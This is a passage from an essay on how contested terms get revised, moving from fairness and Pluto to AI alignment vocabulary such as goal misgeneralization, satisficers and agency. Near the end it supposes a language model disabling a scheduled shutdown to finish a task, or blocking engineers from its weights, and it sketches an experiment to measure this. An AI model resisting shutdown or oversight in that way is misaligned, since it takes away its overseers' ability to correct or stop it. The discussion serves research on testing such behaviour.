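Separating the two standards also helped researchers look for compromises. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a two-step system in which an algorithm produces a probability and a person gives a high-risk label to everyone above a threshold. The probabilities can mean the same thing in each group and the labels can have equal error rates, as long as the person applies the threshold mechanically.

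The new terms didn't end the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars often talk past one another because they haven't said what they think fairness requires. Its entry defines the false positive rate as the share of *high-risk labels* that are mistaken, which is not what ProPublica meant by the term. By the entry's definition, both groups in the example have a rate of 40% (70 out of 175 and 42 out of 105), and the disparity ProPublica complained about disappears.

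This was not the first proof of its kind. Researchers who studied educational and employment tests found in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness could not all hold together (Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*), but their finding didn't prevent the dispute over COMPAS.

Smola and Smola prove that two groups can pass every test on a finite list of fairness criteria and still differ in a way that some further test would detect. If every such difference counts as unfairness, we could go on splitting "fair" forever. Hedden would presumably deny that every such difference is unfair.

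### Consciousness and planets

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block argued that "consciousness" covers two different things. A mental state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee. It is *access-conscious* if the person can use its content to reason, speak and act. In one of Block's examples, someone deep in conversation suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside for some time. They may have been hearing it all along without being able to mention it or act on it.

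Block used the distinction to show that an argument about blindsight confused two senses of "consciousness". People with blindsight, which results from brain damage, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can often guess correctly what is there. A thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water in that area. Some researchers concluded that phenomenal consciousness is what allows us to act on what we see. But the patient also lacks access to the information, and that could explain the behaviour just as well.

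Philosophers and many neuroscientists, including some who reject Block's view, now use his terms. Daniel Dennett, for example, thought the difference was only one of degree. The split made their disagreement easier to state, but phenomenal consciousness is still hard to test for because researchers usually have to rely on what people can report.

An authority, the International Astronomical Union, changed the meaning of "planet" in 2006. The year before, astronomers had announced the discovery of Eris, which seemed to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris should have been one too. The Union voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the Union called it a "dwarf planet".

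Only a few hundred of the Union's thousands of members voted, but textbooks soon listed eight planets. Astronomers already relied on the Union to settle names, and teachers needed a list. Some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet. They study features such as mountains and atmospheres, and for that work a world's roundness matters more than what else is near its orbit.

### New names for "alignment"

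In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with someone if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. This became known as "intent alignment". An AI that orders the wrong medicine because it misread a label would be intent-aligned but incompetent.

Other alignment researchers have adopted the term, including Evan Hubinger in a 2020 attempt to sort out the field's vocabulary. Like "access consciousness", it only adds a qualifier to the old word, so people still use "alignment" alone in several senses. Its definition also relies on the word "trying", so anyone applying it to a language model still has to decide what it takes for a system to have a goal.

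A more ambitious proposal was to replace "alignment" with "aimability" and "goalcraft". Its author worried that without a word for the problem of choosing good goals, researchers would be drawn to the easier problem of making AIs follow instructions, where they can show measurable progress. Respondents to the author's Twitter polls were about evenly split over which of these two problems "alignment" meant. This is some evidence that the term is ambiguous, though the respondents may not be typical. One reader suggested "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment instead.

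Neither pair has replaced "alignment". When Jha and colleagues set out three competing ideals in 2026, they presented them as meanings of "AI alignment".

Hubinger and colleagues introduced "inner alignment" in 2019 for the problem of making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the one it was trained on. A network counts as a mesa-optimizer only if it searches, and researchers usually couldn't tell whether a network did. Some began to use "inner alignment" for the problem of any network learning the wrong goal, whether or not it searched. In 2020 Hubinger proposed keeping the narrow meaning and calling the broader problem "objective robustness".

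In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and others used Hubinger's new term in the title of a paper about agents that play video games. One agent had trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. They later replaced the term in the title with "goal misgeneralization", the name that spread. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use it, as does Google DeepMind.

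The example of the agent running past the coin may have helped the term "goal misgeneralization" catch on. But a popular name doesn't guarantee a clear concept, and Uuk and colleagues still called goal misgeneralization "poorly defined" in 2026.

### What should "AI safety" cover?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini keep the name "AI safety" but try to change what people count under it, arguing that it should cover all work aimed at reducing harm from AI. They reject two narrower concepts. One covers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the other covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

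They object that the first concept would arbitrarily exclude much of the field's central work. For example, research on how well models resist malicious inputs concerns present systems as much as future ones. They also point out that when a language model produces hate speech or instructions for making bombs, both come from the text it was trained on. The second concept would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

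Someone might worry that the broad concept would draw resources away from preventing catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this work would still get priority if it did the most to reduce harm, but not automatically. They suspect that it doesn't reduce harm more than other work does. A funder who suspected the opposite could accept their concept and keep funding the same projects, so the change of concept may matter less than the disagreement about which harms are likely.

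Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that researchers on both kinds of harm share conferences, and that funders support work that doesn't claim to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone could check whether this has happened, but they offer no evidence that anyone has taken up their proposal.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had quoted the American institute's mission description as a sign that people already accepted something like their broad concept of AI safety.

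### Can anyone control what a word means?

Herman Cappelen doubts that people can control how a word's meaning changes. He thinks that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how people introduced the word, how they passed it on, and what the world is like. A standard example is "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo applied the name to the island by mistake and others followed, so its meaning changed without anyone planning it.

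Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, quotes Cappelen as calling the process by which reference changes "inscrutable" and "out of our control". Cappelen argues that we don't know enough about this process to predict changes or bring them about. His example is the US Supreme Court, which has treated corporations as persons without changing what ordinary speakers mean by "person".

Thomasson answers that the courts were asking for too large a change in everyday speech. They did give "person" a technical legal meaning, which was enough to change the legal standing of corporations. On Thomasson's view, a word's meaning consists of social norms about how to use it, and people can change these as they change other norms, through public argument, official rules, or trendsetters whom others copy. A change is more likely to succeed if it isn't too far from what people already do.

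It also helps if the word has no established everyday meaning. Thomasson compares two terms in the *DSM*, the American manual of mental disorders: "bipolar disorder", which had no everyday meaning, and "depression", which did. People therefore often say "clinical depression" when they mean the condition in the manual.

Other philosophers have replied to Cappelen by proposing more modest goals. Mark Pinder thinks conceptual engineers can work mainly with what a speaker means on a particular occasion, such as in one paper, even if they can't change what a word means in the language. Steffen Koch thinks a community can have collective control over meanings in the long run.

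These replies seem right about small groups of experts. Hubinger and colleagues could define "mesa-optimizer" because nobody else was using the word. "Agent" is more like "depression", since it has an everyday meaning that no research group can control. But even experts don't always cooperate. In their introduction to a collection of papers on conceptual engineering, Cappelen and Plunkett let the contributors use that term in different ways, and said that policing the terminology would be "an exercise in futility".

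### Standards, software and sales

Standards bodies can write definitions, but people need a reason to follow them. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard in 2022 that defines an AI agent, roughly, as an automated entity that responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. OpenAI and Anthropic still use their own definitions, and the standard is little help in deciding whether a thermostat has goals. The astronomers had an easier task because they could list the known planets and check which met their conditions.

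Software can be more persuasive than a document. IBM, Microsoft and Google have released toolkits for testing whether algorithms are fair. A developer who uses one has to choose particular measures, such as the difference between two groups' false positive rates, which makes the different meanings of "fair" harder to ignore. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the impossibility proofs forced researchers to accept that they have to choose explicitly between measures.

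If a popular benchmark claims to measure "agency", developers who report their scores will spread its definition of the term whether or not they agree with it. They may never read the definition, since they can run the test without it.

Companies also have financial reasons to prefer some meanings. Northpointe defended the standard of fairness its product came closer to meeting, and declined to comment on the proofs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a narrow concept of AI safety would let companies talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. A company that sells "agents" likewise has little reason to adopt a definition its product doesn't meet.

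## How should these terms be revised or split?

### Starting from the concept or from the danger

Adam Shimi thinks that "goal-directedness" has a core meaning, close to what we see in people, and that researchers should find that meaning first and then adapt it to AI alignment. He models this approach on the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on knowledge and causation. Halpern goes through philosophers' puzzle cases, writes a formal definition, and then alters it to suit the problem at hand, even if the result seems odd compared with ordinary usage.

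The alternative is to start from the arguments about AI risk and define the term as whatever property they require. Shimi tried this too, using Stephen Omohundro's argument that AIs with goals will improve themselves and become more rational. Both parts of the argument relied on the idea that a goal-directed system does what helps it reach its goal. But this was the idea Shimi wanted to define, so the argument didn't seem to add anything to the definition.

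One critic worried that Shimi's tests against intuition could rule out a definition that works well in the arguments about risk. Another doubted that there was a core to find, since nobody has a formal definition of tables or democracy either. The second critic would list the traits that could make an advanced AI dangerous, such as making long-term plans, and find those that add a lot of danger but little capability. The next step would be to look for ways to train AIs without those traits.

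Shimi largely agreed, and accepted that a good definition could break some intuitions if it suited the arguments about risk. By the end, they disagreed mainly about which approach would be quicker. Starting from the danger seems better for a developer who has to decide this year which systems to monitor, because even an incomplete list of traits is some help. But if we define "goal-directed" as "having whatever makes a system resist shutdown", then goal-directed systems resist shutdown by definition, and we still don't know whether any particular AI is goal-directed.

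### One idea behind several words

In *Meaning and Agency*, Abram Demski tries to explain optimization, agency and even the meaning of words through a single relation, called endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if she would adopt it on learning what it was:

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = p") = p

For example, Alice and Bob both think a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed either way, and then Bob looks at it. If Alice learned that Bob was now 99% sure of heads, she would be 99% sure too.

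Endorsement also applies to choices. Alice sees Bob as optimizing for something if she would copy his choice if she wanted the same thing. This is Demski's selection when the value of a choice depends only on the choice, and control when it also depends on the rest of the world. In the case of control, Alice sees Bob as an agent. On this account, a word's literal meaning is whatever its users optimize it to correspond to.

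Endorsement requires only your actual beliefs, and Demski's use of it is meant to avoid a problem with Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, which compares an outcome with what would have happened without the optimizer. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random, and you wouldn't expect that driver to reach the airport, though you do expect your friend to. To construct this baseline, you have to forget that your friend is trying to reach the airport and remember everything else, so you must already have recognized your friend as an agent.

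The drawback is that agency now depends on what the observer knows. A commenter objected that children are clearly agents, even to an adult who does everything better than they do. Demski answered that children often do surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and that when they don't, we can judge them from the viewpoint of an observer with less information or computing time. That may work, but someone has to choose the weaker observer, which is much like choosing a baseline.

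Demski also hoped to rank agents by how much Alice trusts them. She trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but not the other way round. Another commenter showed that these comparisons can fail to form a consistent ranking. Suppose Alice has to guess a coin toss. Bob is right 75% of the time, Carol is right 99% of the time, and a lamp lights up only when Carol is wrong. Alice would follow Carol whatever Bob said, and she would follow Bob whether or not the lamp was lit, because the lamp alone gives no information about the coin. But if the lamp lit up after Carol's guess, Alice would guess the opposite, so she doesn't trust Carol more than the lamp. Demski accepted the counterexample, so for now the framework connects several terms without giving a reliable scale for any of them.

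### Mapping the meanings or dropping the word

Psychologists have had similar trouble with "working memory", the ability that lets you hold a six-digit login code in mind while you switch to another window. Gomez-Lavin (2024) argues in *Working Memory Is as Working Memory Does* that a broad definition covers many different brain mechanisms. A narrow one, such as whatever we use to put a string of letters in alphabetical order, might pick out a single mechanism, but findings about it probably won't apply to other tasks. Gomez-Lavin once said that working memory "doesn't exist", but now proposes keeping the term and mapping what each task requires people to hold in mind or rearrange, and which mechanisms they use to do it.

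Nora Ammann has applied the idea to alignment. Researchers would go through the literature and record the *operational definition* behind each use of a word like "agency", "planning" or "deception", meaning what the paper measures or computes. This would help because papers often use the broad word in the abstract but study something much narrower.

A map would stop people from averaging two unrelated scores for "agency", but it wouldn't show which score matters for a particular argument, and it would need regular updates. The Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM? e pluribus unum* points out that rival theories of working memory come with rival definitions, and regards this as a sign of scientific progress. Even its most general definition includes some theory, such as the assumption that working memory has limited capacity.

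Eliminativists would rather drop a word than map its different meanings. *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism* distinguishes four responses to a word that turns out to have several useful meanings. We can carry on as before, keep the word but base no theory on it, replace it with modified versions (as biologists do when they write "biospecies" or "ecospecies"), or stop using it.

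The paper recommends *selective* eliminativism, which drops a word in some discussions and keeps it in others. The case for dropping a word is stronger if it serves many theoretical purposes, or if a conclusion depends heavily on what it means. Mathematicians use "geometry" in many ways, but they can keep the word because their formal claims don't depend on it. By contrast, philosophers who argued about whether classical electrodynamics is consistent had almost the same theory in mind, but small differences in what they counted as part of it led them to opposite answers.

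### A procedure

We can combine these strategies. Mapping finds the meanings, the arguments about risk show which differences matter, and elimination is for the places where a conclusion depends on the word. For each term:

1. List the senses in use.
2. Find a case on which they give different verdicts.
3. Check whether an argument, measurement or safety claim depends on the difference. If none does, leave the word alone.
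4. Ask whether one sense explains the others. If it does, keep the word for that sense.
5. Compare the cost of new vocabulary with the confusion it would remove.

No group of researchers has agreed to the proposals below, and someone more reluctant to introduce new vocabulary could reasonably reject several of them.

### Three names for satisficers

An expected-utility satisficer finds the gamble with a tiny chance of a great many paperclips acceptable, but a capped maximizer doesn't. Armstrong's claim that satisficers tend to become maximizers also depends on which sense is meant, because a capped maximizer already is one. Since none of the senses of "satisficer" explains the others, alignment researchers should write "search satisficer", "expected-utility satisficer" or "capped maximizer" in their arguments instead of "satisficer" alone. These names are easy to adopt because they consist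 of familiar words. Economists and planning researchers don't need to change their usage.

The best objection is that three names are too few, because they don't separate how an agent searches from what it counts as good enough. Simon's house seller examines options in turn and wants every possible outcome to be acceptable. Another search satisficer might examine options the same way but only want an acceptable average, so it would take a gamble that Simon's seller would reject because some outcomes are unacceptable. Besides using the names, authors would still have to say what the threshold applies to.

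The split would be pointless if the three designs behaved alike in practice. To test this, someone could build all three for the same tasks and compare how often each takes needless precautions or creates helpers.

### Mild optimization as an aim

Quantilizers, aspiration-based agents and risk-averse AIs are all proposed ways to make AI less extreme. But in the example with a hundred plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 seldom picks the disastrous one, while a risk-averse maximizer always does. So the claim that a system is safe because it is a "mild optimizer" could mean very different things. Here one sense does connect the others, because each mechanism is an attempt to achieve all or part of the same aim. We should keep "mild optimization" for that aim and name each mechanism separately, with its settings.

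A critic could say that a name for an aim is too easy to claim. A company might call its product a mild optimizer because it contains a quantilizer, even if q is 0.01, which in the example means picking the disaster every time. This is a good reason to insist that settings such as q be stated, and to keep the two kinds of name separate so that we can say a particular quantilizer isn't mild.

The proposal assumes "mild optimization" names a single aim. To check this, researchers could give systems that use different mechanisms a small task, such as painting one car pink, and then offer them more money and computing time once they had finished. A mild system should use little of these extra resources. If the mechanisms ranked in very different orders on different reasonable tests of this kind, "mild optimization" would cover several aims, and we should split that term too.

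### What to state about optimization

Definitions of "optimization" differ in how they classify the ball in the bowl and the bottle cap, and warnings about optimizing too hard depend on which definition the speaker has in mind. Demski's notion of endorsement comes closest to explaining the other senses, but it has the problems described above. Introducing a new word for every sense would be difficult because mathematicians, engineers and alignment researchers all use "optimization" constantly. It would be easier to keep the word and, whenever a conclusion depends on it, state the target, the baseline, and whether the claim implies internal search.

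| System | Target | Baseline | Internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | The lowest point | A ball placed at random | No |
| Bottle cap | Water stays in the bottle | The same bottle without a cap | No |
| Metal-strip thermostat | A room at 20 degrees | The same room without a thermostat | No |
| Chess program | A win | Random legal moves | Yes |
| Language model writing a recipe | A readable recipe | Random letters | Unknown |

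Someone who thinks the bottle cap is an optimizer and someone who thinks it isn't could both accept the second row.

The airport example is the hardest case for this proposal, because it isn't obvious what "without the optimizer" means. A commenter replying to Demski suggested comparing the friend with a typical person in the same situation. That comparison is clear enough for someone else to check, though it doesn't give a general definition of a baseline. Flint's definition needs no baseline, so an author who uses it should instead state the starting points and disturbances from which the system reaches its target.

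The third item is worth stating only if internal search affects behaviour. Researchers could take two networks that solve the same Sokoban puzzles equally well, one that plans internally and one that doesn't, and test both on unfamiliar puzzles. If the planner were no better at pursuing its old objective there, and the same were true in other games, we could ignore search when we only want to predict behaviour.

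### Goal-directed towards what?

Two measures of goal-directedness can rank the same pair of mice in opposite orders, so "this model is highly goal-directed" isn't a usable result. A better report would name the goal and the measure, as in "for the goal of building the tallest tower, the model scored 0.75 on Everitt's measure". Nobody has yet found a sense of "goal-directedness" that explains all the others, and the longer phrase adds only a few words.

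The report should also state what the observer assumes the system believes. According to *Math for AI safety*, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a model of the world. In its example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability that the condition is present and looks for the value at which the agent switches treatments.

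Suppose treatment A works only if a condition is present, treatment B works only if it is absent, and the agent switches from B to A when the probability α that the condition is present reaches 0.4. The agent may care equally about all cures and believe that A works 90% of the time when the condition is present and B works 60% of the time when it is absent, since 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.6. Or it may believe that both work equally well in those circumstances but value a cure by A one and a half times as much, perhaps because A's maker pays it a commission. Both explanations fit the switch. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that if we already know what the agent values, and it always chooses well, its responses to enough changes of this kind reveal its model of the relevant causes.

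*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a more serious objection about granularity. If the goal is to get cheese, would legal ownership of some cheese count? If a language model tries to stop engineers from getting administrator access to its weights, does it want to block that access forever, or only until it has finished a task? Naming the goal doesn't settle these questions, because the name can be as vague as "goal-directed" was. The remedy is to give a test for success, such as "no engineer logs in before noon", though the score may then apply only to that test.

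Two findings would count against the proposal. If many systems ranked in the same order under different measures and descriptions of a goal, we could go back to saying "goal-directed" without qualification. If tiny changes to the description changed the scores a lot, even the qualified scores would be useless for prediction.

### Profiles where risk is at issue

"Agent" has more senses than the other terms, and more depends on them, including possible laws. Software engineers face two of these senses at once. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) observes that their "agentic AI" means something rather different from the "agency" of philosophers. Selective elimination suits this word well. It can stay in marketing and textbooks, but anyone assessing a system's risk should describe the system's abilities instead.

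Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores show why. They give both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 out of 5 for autonomy, so even the label "moderately autonomous agent" would not distinguish them. But AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game of Go, while Claude gets 3. A profile for assessing risk should also include the length of task that a system can complete. *Math for AI safety* reports that, on one set of software tasks, AI systems in May 2026 succeeded about half the time at those that take a skilled person about sixteen hours.

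Bent would keep the word "agent" and set minimum requirements for it. A system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its surroundings, pursue adaptable goals in several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet these requirements, and a language model with tools may, depending on its setup. Bent calls the degree to which a system has these properties "agenticness", to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency". The requirements would help people who need to know which systems a benchmark covers. They are less useful for assessing risk, because a system that fails one requirement could meet it once someone connects a new tool, and we can't tell from the label "not an agent" which tool to worry about.

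A profile excludes nothing, so it largely avoids the objection, which Bent considers, that stricter definitions could stifle creativity and exclude valuable research. The stronger objection is that legislators would still have to decide which systems a law covers. They could base the law on a particular ability, for example by requiring a licence for any system that can spend money without approval. But they might fail to foresee which abilities will matter, and companies could design products to stay just outside the rule. A broad word like "agent" might cover a dangerous product that nobody had imagined, although a court would then have to decide what the word meant.

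To test whether profiles are worth the effort, researchers could rate many systems and then record which ones cause accidents. If the question "Does it use tools in a loop?" predicted accidents as well as the full profile did, we should use that question instead.

### One sentence rewritten

Here is a sentence of a familiar kind: "AI agents are optimizers, so they will resist being switched off unless we make them satisficers." Under the proposals above, it might become:

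Suppose a language model must check a hundred files and can run commands on its own server without approval. It will disable a scheduled shutdown more often if the shutdown would come after sixty files than after all hundred. If we make the model a capped maximizer that gains nothing from files after the sixtieth, the difference will shrink.

The new version covers only one kind of model and one task. It replaces "agents" with an ability, "optimizers" with a target (a hundred checked files) and a baseline (the runs in which the shutdown does no harm), and "satisficers" with one particular design. It doesn't imply that the model searches internally.

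Researchers could already test whether a model disables a shutdown because it would interrupt the task. They would first tell the model to disable the shutdown, to check that it can, because otherwise its failure to do so wouldn't be evidence of anything. Then they would run two versions 200 times each, one in which the shutdown would interrupt the task and one in which it wouldn't. If the model disabled the shutdown in 40 runs of the first version and 2 of the second, that would be good evidence that the task was the reason. If it did so in 40 runs of both, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a habit of deleting unfamiliar scripts. A model that recognized the test might behave well for that reason alone, and better wording can't fix that problem.

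The last part of the prediction allows for some remaining difference because a capped maximizer could block the shutdown to check its sixty files again, just as the pink-car AI posted guards. The other two kinds of satisficer need separate predictions. If sixty files are enough for an expected-utility satisficer, it could accept the shutdown or block it, and we can't predict which without knowing how it chooses among acceptable plans. A search satisficer should take the first acceptable option it considers. If researchers built one, they could test this by making it consider "let the shutdown happen" first in half of the runs and last in the other half, then checking whether the order changed its choice.
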